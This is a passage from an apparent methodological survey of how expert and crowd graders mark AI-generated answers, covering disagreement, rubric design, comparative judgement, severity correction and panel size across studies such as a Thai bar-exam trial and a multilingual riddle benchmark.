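The last row comes from a separate part of the crowdworker study, in which Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores for 900 answers with the errors other crowdworkers found in them. Refusals, which omit the whole answer, lowered the score more than any other fault, including factual errors.

The results for the professionals point in opposite directions, although the tasks and the type of grader were the same, because the graders saw different work. GPT-5 followed instructions well but formatted its files badly, which left formatting as the thing to criticize. The total penalty for style in the German translations has a similar explanation, since awkward phrasing was four times as common as omission. Graders can therefore cite style more often than omission, and deduct more points for it in total, even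 if they consider each omission worse.

The penalty for a single error is a better guide to what graders think, and the translators considered omissions worse. But their mark scheme encouraged this view. It defines a major error mainly as one that significantly changes the meaning, and lists a loss of "stylistic quality" among the signs of a minor one. Other schemes also decide in advance how much style counts. The Polish judgment-writing examination and the example of HealthBench scoring give style little weight, while the GCSE creative-writing scheme gives a good deal of weight to spelling and punctuation.

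The GDPval professionals had more freedom, because they only had to choose the better piece of work. Formatting decided many of their choices, but this may reflect the field as much as the design of the test. A client can't use a presentation with overlapping text as it is, but a doctor can still act on a badly laid out paragraph of advice. No study here had the same experts mark the same answers under two mark schemes, so the effects of field and mark scheme can't be separated.

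How often style is marked also depends on the individual grader. Two of the translators working into German applied the same scheme to the same kind of text, but one used the category for awkward style more than usual and the other hardly used it.

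## What graders write and whether it explains the marks

Unlike an overall mark, a written comment can show what a grader objected to. But graders rarely have to list everything that affected the mark.

### How researchers collect and sort comments

The simplest way to collect graders' comments is to leave space for them beside each mark. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, did this when three graders assessed answers from four chatbots. In the first two rounds, the graders scored each answer on five-point scales and explained their scores. In the third, they answered yes-or-no questions about errors and described any problems they found.

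A comment tied to a passage is more precise because it shows which words the grader was reacting to, but omissions are hard to record this way. The examiners in the Thai bar study wrote comments of this kind.

Graders can also choose a reason from a list. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers scored AI answers to riddles from their own communities and picked a label such as "too broad" or "right category, wrong entity". Labels are easy to count, but they work only if the list contains the grader's real reason. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers for studying false statements by AI systems, experts decided whether each answer contained a factual error, marked the words that were wrong and wrote an explanation.

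Researchers have to sort graders' written comments before they can count them. For GDPval, software sorted the professionals' explanations by main reason. Oliveira and colleagues used two analysts, who marked the answers themselves before reading the graders' comments so that hindsight would not influence their view. The researchers give no figure for how often the analysts agreed, and they acknowledge that the patterns found depend partly on how they framed them.

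Sorting comments into omissions and style faults is difficult because some are ambiguous. One grader complained that a response was "too brief", which could mean that it lacked content or just that it was short. The analysts thought the answer was clear and complete, so they took the comment as a wish for more than the question required. They interpreted another comment the same way. When asked which public health problem had stained the 2024 Olympics, the chatbot named one, and the grader objected that there had been several. Another analyst could reasonably have called that an omission, or a fault in the question.

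### What the Thai examiners praised and faulted

Akarajaradwong and colleagues released 1,164 examiner comments with the 150 examination answers, the reference answers and the marks. That is roughly six to eight comments each time an examiner marked an answer. The paper does not report how many of the comments concern omissions, errors or style, but anyone who reads Thai could count them in the public dataset.

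The paper translates five of the examiners' comments, on three answers:

| Answer | Examiner and mark | What the examiner credited | What the examiner faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | A, 1 | Conclusion acceptable | Leaves out the decisive section and the good-faith exception |
| C1 | B, 7 | Both conclusions correct and supported by the reasoning | Implies the decisive section without naming it |
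| C2 | A, 1 | Conclusion correct | Ignores the difference between registering and publishing the change of directors; reaches the conclusion by a wrong route |
| C4 | A, 0 | Nothing | Does not engage with the law on partners' liability; cites provisions that do not apply |
| C4 | B, 4 | Partly recognises the rule on liability to outsiders | Misses the contrasting rule on relations between partners; reaches the wrong conclusion |

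All five comments mention something missing, and three also mention something wrong. None mentions wording, length, order or handwriting.

This is weak evidence that the examiners ignored style. The five comments are a tiny part of the collection, and they come from answers on which the examiners disagreed about the law. The official mark scheme also gives marks only for the conclusion and the reasoning, so an examiner who disliked a candidate's prose had little reason to say so. The five comments read like overall verdicts, so the others, which are on particular passages, may differ.

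The comments on question C4 include information that marks can't convey. The question was about three partners who sell grilled chicken. One of them orders fresh chicken although the other two object, and the supplier wants to know who has to pay. According to the reference answer, all three are liable, because a partner's objection affects only the partners, not outsiders.

On C1, the examiners agreed about what the candidate had written but disagreed about how much credit it deserved. On C4, A and B seem to disagree about what the answer contained. A found no engagement with the law on partners' liability, while B found that the candidate had partly recognised the central rule. Three AI graders also listed provisions on partnerships that the candidate had cited. A may not have counted citing a provision as engaging with it, but a third examiner could settle much of this disagreement by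 rereading the answer.

B's comment does not fully explain B's mark. The mark scheme allows at most 4 for an answer with the wrong conclusion, and only if the reasoning is "good". B gave it 4, but B's only praise in the comment was that the candidate partly recognised one rule. The rest of the comment listed failings. A reader who saw only the comment would probably have guessed a lower mark.

### The same mark for different reasons

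Two of the AI graders, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also gave C4 a 4, but for a different reason. Both marked the conclusion as right and the reasoning as only somewhat acceptable. The mark scheme's ranges overlap, so a 4 can mean either a wrong conclusion with good reasoning or a right conclusion with weaker reasoning. B and the two AI graders agree perfectly on C4 if only their marks are compared. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had to use the examiners' comments to infer which tier each examiner had in mind.

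Written reasons can also conflict over what an answer contains. On C2, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave 7, but Claude credited the candidate with relying on the good-faith exception in section 1023/1, while GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that the exception was not explicit. GPT-5.4 Pro also credited the candidate with citing the difference between registration and publication, which A said the candidate had ignored. A comment is therefore not a reliable record of the answer, even when the mark is reasonable.

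#### Native speakers and riddles

The riddle study measured this kind of disagreement on a much larger scale. Its 167 writers produced 6,191 riddles in 51 languages, and native speakers scored the answers of 28 versions of AI systems. The graders were experts because they knew their own culture, not because they had a professional qualification. They gave each answer 0 (incorrect), 1 (admits not knowing), 2 (partly correct) or 3 (correct), and used 13 response types to explain the scores.

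In 19 communities, a second native speaker independently graded some of the same answers. On 4,018 of these, the two graders agreed closely about whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.80). Kappa ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda, excluding two communities with too few correct answers. Agreement on the response type was only 0.31, or 0.41 if different types with the same score count as partial agreement.

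One German riddle shows how this can happen. It asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and the answer is *Schicksalstag*, the "day of fate". This is a name for 9 November, which Germans write as 9.11. and on which several turning points in German history fell. Native speakers' labels for four wrong answers were:

| AI answer | Label | Grader's note |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Right category, wrong entity | – |
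| 11 September 2001 | Right category, wrong entity | Direct German translation |
| The attack of 11 September 2001, also known as 9/11 | Other | Misread the date format |
| The Reichstag fire (1933) | Hallucinated | Unrelated |

The second and third answers make the same mistake but have different labels. The Reichstag fire really happened, but it counts as "hallucinated" because the definition includes anything completely irrelevant. "9 November" is the right date without its name, so another grader might have called it partly correct and labelled it "wrong level of detail". All four labels are defensible, but so are several alternatives.

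Nguyen and colleagues blame the guidelines for most of the disagreement. Graders were unsure how to separate invented answers from wrong entities, when to give partial credit, and whether a valid answer that differed from the reference needed its own label. Uncertainty about that label lowers kappa even when both graders think the answer is good. Graders therefore disagreed about what was wrong with an answer less often than the kappa of 0.31 suggests.

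The list of labels also affects how graders treat missing detail:

| Label | Score | AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 0 | 32,161 |
| Right category, wrong entity | 0 | 20,661 |
| Too broad | 0 | 9,195 |
| Other incorrect, with a note | 0 | 8,705 |
| Wrong level of detail | 2 | 4,328 |
| Confuses related cultures or regions | 2 | 1,554 |
| Different valid answer | 3 | 8,187 |
| Correct, but in English | 3 | 515 |
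| Correct, no label | 3 | 12,636 |

"Too broad" and "wrong level of detail" are the closest labels to omission, and together they cover about 13% of the responses that native speakers graded. "Too broad" scores 0 and "wrong level of detail" scores 2, so two graders who agree that an answer isn't specific enough could still be two points apart. The label closest to a style fault is for correct answers in English instead of the riddle's language, and these get full marks. The answers are usually only a few words long, which leaves little room for other style faults.

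Loosely applied labels can still carry information. Nguyen and colleagues compared native speakers' labels with the verdicts of two AI graders. The AI graders rejected 25% to 29% of the answers labelled "different valid answer", but only about 5% of those labelled simply correct. If the native speakers had used the first label at random, the two rates should have been about the same.

#### Closer agreement on error types

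Experts and reviewers working on HalluTruthQA-4K agreed far better about reasons:

| What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer contained a factual error | 0.92 |
| Broad type of error | 0.86 |
| Detailed type of error | 0.80 |

Here too, agreement falls slightly as the categories become finer. The hard cases involved distinguishing between, for example, a claim that lacked support, one that cited the wrong source and one that added an overly specific detail. Agreement on the detailed type is still as high as the native speakers' agreement on whether a riddle answer was correct.

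Part of the contrast could arise because the figures for error types cover only answers that had a type label, which probably excludes many disputes over whether there was an error. In the riddle study, such disputes lowered agreement on labels as well. The reviewers may also have seen the experts' labels before giving their own. Translators often accepted a colleague's marks, so people who check a label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. Even so, the result is evidence that graders can sometimes agree on reasons.

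#### One answer, three complaints

Graders' reasons can vary even more when they write in free text. In the third round of the study by Oliveira and colleagues, one question was about laws restricting AI in Portuguese public schools. The chatbot LeChat replied that no law banned it and mentioned a relevant national measure. All three graders gave the answer the same unfavourable verdict, but one thought it was out of date, one thought it was incomplete and one thought it was off topic.

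Only the second of these complaints is clearly about an omission. The analysts considered the answer basically sound and suspected that the graders had marked it down for being short. If so, none of the three comments gave the real reason. But the analysts were guessing, and the graders may have meant what they wrote.

### The same complaint at different prices

One question in the second round asked the chatbots to help plan a journey by public transport to a meeting at a given time. One grader wrote that the reply contained no actual train schedule and gave it the lowest possible score for relevance. Another wrote that it had no train timetable or travel costs and gave it a middling score. The third gave it the highest score and left no comment.

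The first two graders noticed the same omission but disagreed about how much it mattered, as the clinicians did when they judged facts missing from hospital summaries. A comment can show which rule a grader applied, in this case that a travel plan needs a timetable, without showing how many marks the grader thinks an answer should lose for breaking it.

The graders also recorded this omission under relevance, although many people would expect it under completeness. Oliveira and colleagues list many such confusions. In the first round, graders confused correctness with depth, and relevance with five other criteria. A low mark for correctness could therefore mean that an answer was accurate but lacked depth. Removing the criterion names from the form and asking only questions did not end the confusion.

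Graders sometimes gave good scores alongside negative remarks, or gave scores that their explanations did not support. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that an overall feeling about the answer often determined the score.

#### Length and references

According to Oliveira and colleagues, that feeling depended heavily on how long an answer was and how many references it had. On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and the other chatbots wrote between 386 and 914. The graders were generally satisfied with Gemini's answer and less satisfied with LeChat's, the shortest. On another question, DeepSeek's average score was close to 5 out of 5 although 48 of its sources were missing. One grader noted that some references were missing but added that the two available ones were credible.

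The examples are suggestive, but they don't isolate the effect of length. LeChat's bus answer was also worse because it relied on flight rules and gave a wrong telephone number. The graders did not report either fault. They objected that LeChat had not looked up the bus company's own refund policy, which is a complaint about missing content. Content also seemed to explain why the researchers on SciArena chose longer answers.

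The graders' background matters too. All three belonged to the research team and worked in communication technology, so they were not specialists in transport, health services or education law. A specialist who knows the refund rules has less need to judge an answer by its number of references. The graders also described the workload as overwhelming, which would encourage anyone to rely on first impressions.

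### Faults that graders leave unmentioned

When a grader's comment doesn't mention a fault in an answer, the grader may have missed the fault, noticed it and thought it harmless, or deducted marks for it without saying so. Only the last affects the mark, and readers can't tell from the comment which happened.

The mark sometimes helps to narrow this down. One user in the first round wanted to see Japan's cherry blossom but could travel only in mid-May. LeChat suggested three blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the trees would mostly have finished flowering. All three graders rated the answer as relevant. The unsuitable festivals evidently had little or no effect on that rating, whether the graders overlooked them or forgave them.

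A deduction is harder to interpret when the grader doesn't fully explain it. Examiner B took three marks off C1, and the only fault B identified in the published comment was the unnamed section. B may have deducted all three marks for that omission, or may have had other reservations, including about style. Graders in the chatbot study sometimes gave no explanation for a score. In the riddle study, well over half of the responses that native speakers marked as correct had no label explaining why. Some of these may have been valid alternatives to the reference answer that nobody recorded as such.

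Researchers can make the problem worse by concentrating on what graders wrote. In the first round, Oliveira and colleagues selected cases that had a comment or a score between the two extremes. This could leave out answers with full marks and no comment, where a missed error is most likely. They examined every case in the second round and so found many of the faults that the graders had not reported.

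Counting comments can therefore overstate or understate how much a fault affects the marks. If 60% of comments mention omissions and 10% mention style, omissions did not necessarily lose six times as many marks. Graders may feel obliged to justify a deduction for missing content but take off a mark for poor writing without comment. They may also mention small faults of style without deducting anything, as the translators could with a neutral remark.

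The translators' scheme avoids unexplained deductions because only the errors that graders mark can lower the score. But the score doesn't reflect errors that nobody marks, and the translators missed many on a first reading.

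## Ways to make expert marking more consistent

Two graders can mark the same answer differently because one is stricter, one missed a fault, they read an unclear rule differently, or they disagree about what a good answer is. Each method for improving consistency addresses only some of these causes. Some methods also raise the agreement figure without making any mark more accurate.

### Training with sample answers

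In the usual procedure, graders mark a few answers alone, compare their marks, and discuss ambiguities in the mark scheme until they agree on a shared reading. They then mark the main set separately. The three graders in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of AI voice assistants, did this with five recorded sessions before marking 209. *MedMeta* (2026), which tests AI summaries of medical research, instead taught its graders the researchers' standard by showing them sample answers with the correct marks and the reasons for them.

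Training mainly removes disagreement over unclear rules, and only over the rules that the practice samples raise. Few studies report agreement both before and after training. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two graders practised on one example and then answered three yes/no questions about each of 120 records of AI agents at work. On one question they agreed on only 65% of the records. After recalibrating they agreed on 74%, a gain of 11 records. Kappa was still only 0.31, because both graders usually answered yes and would have agreed on about 63% by chance. They were also seeing the records for a second time, which may by itself have raised agreement.

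*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) has a stronger design in one respect, because it shows whether graders moved towards the intended standard after a workshop or only towards each other. Seven graders marked a sample before and after the workshop, and the researchers compared both sets of marks with those of three experts. But the second round seems to have used the same sample, so it partly tested what the graders remembered from the workshop. It would be fairer to test them on new answers in the second round.

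The main demand is on experts' time. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting AI models for particular countries and fields, recommends checking draft instructions against a checklist and revising them before the experts meet, so that the experts don't spend the session finding gaps an editor could have found.

### Breaking one judgement into smaller ones

A grader who judges an answer piece by piece relies less on a general impression. *LongEval* (2023), an early trial of this idea, had graders check whether each clause of a long AI-written summary was faithful to the source, instead of judging larger stretches of text. The standard deviation between graders' scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8. In a summary with 40 clauses, wrongly rejecting one clause lowers a score out of 100 by 2.5 points, whereas a poor general impression could easily lower it by 20.

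The smaller spread is an improvement only if the summaries' scores still differ from each other as much as before. This can be checked with an intraclass correlation but not with a standard deviation. The method also can't find omissions, and it requires many more verdicts, although judging half of the clauses put the summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89).

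Using fewer levels can also help. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two readers sorted AI answers into five levels, which distinguished partial corrections from unchanged and degraded answers. They agreed on 68% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.54 (another passage in the paper gives 0.45). The paper attributes the disagreement to the boundaries between levels rather than to the readers, and bases its results on a yes/no version, which had a kappa of 0.68.

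Splitting a judgement into smaller ones helps when the smaller ones are easier to make, but it does not always raise agreement. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, cites earlier research in which graders agreed more on one overall mark than on marks for separate aspects of the writing. A likely reason is that judging "organisation" relies on impression as much as judging the whole essay does, whereas a single clause can be checked against a source.

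### Rewriting unclear criteria

Disagreement can show which criteria need rewriting. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) set out to improve a 21-item yes/no checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time. They compared human experts' verdicts on 38 studies of post-traumatic stress with those of five AI systems.

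One item asked whether a study gave the number of cases in each group "for all models tested". The AI graders often answered yes after finding the numbers for some of the models, while the human verdict was no unless the study gave them all. The new checklist asks separately about the final model and about all the models. The researchers also replaced vague terms with things a reader can observe, removed follow-up questions that depended on an earlier answer, and limited the items to what a paper could be expected to report. They dropped several other items.

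Agreement among the human and the five AI graders rose from 0.41 to 0.60 (Fleiss' kappa). Part of this gain is automatic, since the researchers dropped some of the most disputed items. The figure also mostly reflects agreement between AI systems, which make up ten of the 15 pairs of graders. Kappa between the human verdicts and those of each AI system rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73. But the researchers converted the old human verdicts to fit the new items instead of collecting new verdicts, so the study doesn't show whether two people would agree more with the new checklist.

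In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, by Olvet, Kruidering and colleagues (2026), medical teachers used a similar process on exam questions. For each of four questions, one teacher and GPT-4 marked all the students' answers. At least two teachers then reviewed every answer where the marks differed, decided which mark was right, and revised the mark scheme. They repeated this until GPT-4 had marked the answers three times.

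| Question | Type of scheme | Weighted kappa, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited syndrome | List of points | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Two types of bacteria | List of points | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Drug doses | Overall judgement | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Drug poisoning | Overall judgement | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Clearer schemes explain only part of the rise, because the teachers also corrected their own marks between rounds. They had been too generous, for example by crediting statements that were true but didn't answer the question. All three rounds used the same student answers, so the final schemes may suit those answers better than new ones.

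Adding a reference answer sometimes made marking worse. Agreement on the drug-poisoning question fell after the teachers added one in round 3. On the bacteria question, GPT-4 deducted a mark from students who left out a phrase that appeared in the reference answer but earned no points under the marking scheme. A human grader could make the same mistake, so a marking scheme should state which parts of a reference answer are required.

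### A fixed cost for an omission

Graders can notice the same omission but deduct different marks for it, as happened with the question on drug doses. Students had to point out that the patient's kidneys were working poorly, and an answer that didn't could earn at most 4 out of 6. Seven answers had only this fault. In the first round, the teacher gave all seven a 5 and GPT-4 gave them a 3. The teachers then defined each mark more clearly, and GPT-4 later gave the right mark to answers of this kind that the teacher had marked wrongly.

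The Thai bar examination needs a rule like this for item C1, the answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section and received marks of 1, 7 and 8. Here is an invented rule for answers with the right conclusion:

1. Mark each part of the question out of 10, then average the parts.
2. Decide whether the answer states the substance of the decisive rule, in any words.
3. If it does, choose a mark as though the candidate had named the section. Deduct 2 if the section is unnamed.
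4. If it does not, give 2 or 3.

Step 1 follows existing practice. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, translates the official regulation, under which examiners should first decide a mark for each issue. The benchmark averages the parts in the same way.

The decisive section matters only to the first part of C1's question. An examiner could mark that part as follows:

| Examiner's view of the first part | Mark before deduction | Final mark |
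|---|---|---|
| States the rule; reasoning very good | 9–10 | 7–8 |
| States the rule; reasoning good | 7–8 | 5–6 |
| States the rule; reasoning acceptable | 5–6 | 3–4 |
| Does not state the rule | – | 2–3 |

Examiners B and C thought the reasoning was good, so each would give 5 or 6. Examiner A would do the same if the missing section number was A's only objection. If A still thought the candidate had never stated the good-faith rule, A would give 2 or 3. If all three gave the second part 7, the totals would lie between 4.5 and 6.5, a gap of at most 2 marks instead of 7.

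The examiners could still differ by up to 4 marks on the first part over whether the candidate's words amount to the rule. They could differ by 2 or more over whether the rest of the reasoning is good or only acceptable, and by 1 over where in the range the answer belongs. The first disagreement is now over a yes/no question, which another examiner could settle by rereading the text.

Much of the improvement comes from step 1, which stops a fault in one part from ruining the mark for the other. The deduction of 2 is arbitrary, and a Bar Council that expects lawyers to cite their authority might prefer 5. The rule would not settle item C2, where A thought the candidate had reached the conclusion through wrong reasoning. Such rules also require someone to list the decisive content of every question in advance, though the Thai reference answers already name the sections.

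### Separate marks for style

A separate style mark lets graders record that an answer is clumsy or too long, so they have less reason to lower its accuracy mark. Organisers have to define what counts as style and either report the style mark separately or give it a fixed weight, as the Polish committee did with 10 points out of 100. This adds little work, but the benefit is unproven because none of the trials here had the same graders mark with and without a style scale. Graders can also let one impression influence every scale, as one of the psychiatrists may have done.

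Marking style separately from content doesn't make graders agree about style. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed the marks that 15 trained graders gave to summaries of news articles. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.50 for factual accuracy and 0.48 for coverage of the important content, but only 0.31 for coherence, or how easily the summary reads on its own. The figures for accuracy and coherence probably understate agreement, because the graders gave so many summaries the top mark on those two scales.

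Some aspects of style are harder to judge than others. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied another set of news summaries and measured how erratic the human marks were after adjusting for severity. Of the coherence judgements, 57% were more erratic than the median for all judgements, compared with 49% for fluency, 51% for consistency with the source and 43% for relevance. A single style mark would combine fluency with coherence, but marking style separately from accuracy at least keeps disputes about coherence out of the accuracy score.

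### The number of points on the scale

Researchers often choose a marking scale out of habit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six AI systems marked the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items ranged from sentence pairs, marked for similarity, to answers to open questions.

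| Scale | ICC between the human average and the AI average | ICC of the average of 12 people | ICC of one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.65 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.57 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.63 |

Human graders agreed most closely with AI graders on the 0–5 scale. The last column, calculated from the one before it, suggests that people also agreed most with each other on that scale. Changing the scale is easy, but the differences are modest. The 0–100 scale did nearly as well as 0–5, so the results don't support a rule that fewer points are better. Graders could also use fractions on every scale, so 0–5 was not really coarser.

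The best scale also varied by task. For answers to open questions, which are most like the items experts mark, human and AI graders agreed most on the 0–10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5). The students were not specialists, so experts might respond to the scales differently.

### Adjudication

When two independent marks differ by more than a set amount, the graders can discuss the answer or a third person can decide. This works well for slips, because one grader can point to the passage that the other missed. The teachers in the medical examination study found answers that both the teacher and GPT-4 had marked wrongly, often because each had overlooked a different fault. Those answers came up for review only because the two marks differed, so this method does not catch answers where both graders miss the same fault and give the same mark.

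The amount of work depends on how often graders disagree. After two rounds, the graders of AI agents still disagreed on 80 verdicts across 62 of the 120 records, so more than half of the records went to a meeting.

Adjudication leaves one mark per answer, which doesn't show how reliable that mark is, so *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports agreement from before any discussion. A better test would be whether a second panel settles on the same marks. Van der Kuil and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a tool for judging medical trials, in which Hartling and colleagues found low reliability both between individual reviewers and between the agreed verdicts of pairs. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

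### Ranking answers from paired choices

In comparative judgement, graders never give a mark. They see two answers at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a quality *q*:

probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_i − q_j))

Answers of equal quality each win half the time. A quality gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

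Comparing answers in pairs removes differences in severity, because a strict grader and a lenient one can choose the same winner. It also spreads each answer over many graders, so no single rogue judgement can decide a result, as the English exam board AQA notes in *Comparative Judgement*. Graders can still disagree about particular answers. Examiner A would probably still have ranked answer C1 below answers that examiners B and C thought were worse.

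A ranking alone can't show whether even the best answer is good enough. AQA's *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* describes solving this by including scripts known to lie on the grade boundaries. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well AI systems represent the past, similarly compares each new answer with a fixed set of existing ones. Its researchers turned to paired comparisons for 346 questions after finding that even experts could not sort the answers cleanly into pass and fail.

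#### A trial with 51 lawyers

The best evidence on experts comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each of 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. The researchers told it to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then alternated between two methods, scoring the three answers against a mark scheme written by legal experts on some tasks and comparing the answers in pairs on others.

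| | Mark scheme | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that favoured the answer meant to be better | 54% | 67% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time for one judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

For a single judgement, the difference is 13 percentage points. The rank correlations make the gap look much larger because they pool many lawyers' judgements on just three levels, which turns a modest but steady tendency into a nearly perfect order. Lawyers chose the same quality level as the majority of their colleagues only 66% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers.

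The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage of paired choices over guessing was associated with length. By a rough calculation, the remainder would put paired choices at about 56%, close to the mark scheme's 54%. They point out that thorough legal work may have to be longer, so favouring longer answers isn't necessarily bias.

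The time saving also depends on how many answers there are. Each comparison covers two answers, so at these speeds comparing is quicker than scoring only if each answer appears in fewer than five comparisons. With three answers per task, each answer appeared in two comparisons. Comparing every pair among 50 answers would take 1,225 comparisons and about 39 hours, while scoring each answer once would take about four hours.

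In a smaller test with image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found higher agreement on paired choices than on direct ratings. Another drawback of the method is that a choice doesn't show whether the losing answer left something out, was wrong or just read badly. Yang and colleagues suggest giving graders the mark scheme as a guide while they compare.

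### Correcting marks for severity

Researchers can also leave the marking alone and adjust the marks afterwards. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model. It estimates the odds that a grader gives a mark of *k* rather than *k* − 1:

log(odds) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the grader − threshold for mark *k*

Suppose the other terms add up to 1. A grader of average severity (0) then has log-odds of 1 and gives the higher mark 73% of the time, while a stricter grader with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time. The model estimates each grader's severity from answers that several graders have marked, then estimates the mark that a grader of average severity would have given.

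For this to work, the graders' workloads must overlap. If one doctor marks only cardiology answers and another marks only dermatology, a low average could come from a strict doctor or from weak answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish advise collecting three to five marks per answer and having graders share answers across the set. The main drawback is the extra marking this requires.

The correction can change which AI system seems best. In the news-summary data, the raw marks put a system called T5 ahead of the other AI systems. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human summaries.

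No independent standard exists to confirm the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. The corrected figures may therefore not share a common scale, which would make the new ranking doubtful.

A larger problem is that the model leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. Cong and colleagues applied it to eight people's marks for 1,600 summaries. Even after accounting for severity, its predictions typically missed the actual marks by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Some of that error comes from the model itself rather than from disagreement, because it gives each summary one level of quality for all four scales and can't represent a summary that is fluent but wrong.

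The standard model also assumes that a grader is equally strict with every answer, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. The assumption fails for examiner A, who was severe mainly on answers with one particular fault. The model would have little to correct in HealthBench, where physicians' general leniency explained only about 2% of the variation. *Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a poor fit as information about the criteria, the graders or the idea being measured, instead of adjusting the model until it fits.

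### Averaging more graders

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable an average of *k* graders will be from the reliability of one:

R(k) = k × R(1) / [1 + (k − 1) × R(1)]

Solving it for *k* gives the number of graders needed to reach a target T:

k = T × [1 − R(1)] / {R(1) × [1 − T]}

When psychiatrists marked chatbots' mental-health advice, the ICC for one grader was 0.269 with all scales pooled. For the graders' averaged marks to reach a reliability of 0.8, it would take (0.8 × 0.731) / (0.269 × 0.2) = 10.9, or about 11 psychiatrists. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, where the ICC was 0.087, it would take about 42. Marking all 360 answers on that scale would then require 15,120 marks, compared with the 1,080 that three psychiatrists gave.

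Researchers can use the formula to plan how many ratings to collect. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests AI systems' drawings, estimated the reliability of one grader from a pilot with 30 drawings. A pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate, so the researchers planned for the low end of its range and collected 12 ratings for each drawing.

Whether to spend extra money on more graders or more answers depends on the aim. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that marking every document once gave more stable results than marking half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons of AI systems more reproducible on the same budget.

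A later study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology helps explain the conflict. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study found that researchers need many items but few graders to find the majority verdict, and fewer items but many more graders to capture the full range of opinion. By the site's account, the study concluded that the usual three to five graders per item are too few and that at least ten are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of graders rises when researchers account for each grader's habits across items, from 9 to 20 in one dataset and from 40 to 100 in another.

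#### Disagreements of principle

The Spearman-Brown formula treats graders as interchangeable and their differences as noise that cancels out. That is reasonable for slips, but some differences are matters of principle. Suppose a chatbot's answer recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions being an AI. Two-thirds of psychiatrists accept the answer and give it 4 for boundaries, while the other third insist on the disclaimer and give it 2. A large panel would consistently average about 3.3, but no psychiatrist gave that mark, and it hides the disagreement. The average also depends partly on who is on the panel, since reversing the proportions would lower it to 2.7 for the same answer.

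### Whether graders should have to agree

Several of these methods can produce agreement by overruling an examiner. In the Thai study, dropping examiner A would be the easiest way to raise agreement. Krippendorff's alpha would rise from 0.36 to 0.76 without any change to B's or C's marks.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues object to this kind of consensus because they consider A's reading of the rules legitimate. They add that researchers often choose an AI grader for its agreement with a human panel, which on disputed answers selects graders that share the majority's view. The minority view then disappears from every later test that uses the AI grader. Jafari and colleagues likewise argue that a larger panel would not resolve the psychiatrists' differences.

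The main reply is that some decisions need a single mark. A bar candidate passes or fails, and a hospital either adopts a chatbot or doesn't. Candidates also have a claim to equal treatment, which they don't get if their result depends on which examiner marks the script. A written rule, such as a fixed deduction for not naming a section, still overrides some examiners' judgment, but it does so openly and in the same way for every candidate, whereas averaging the marks hides the fact that anyone was overridden.

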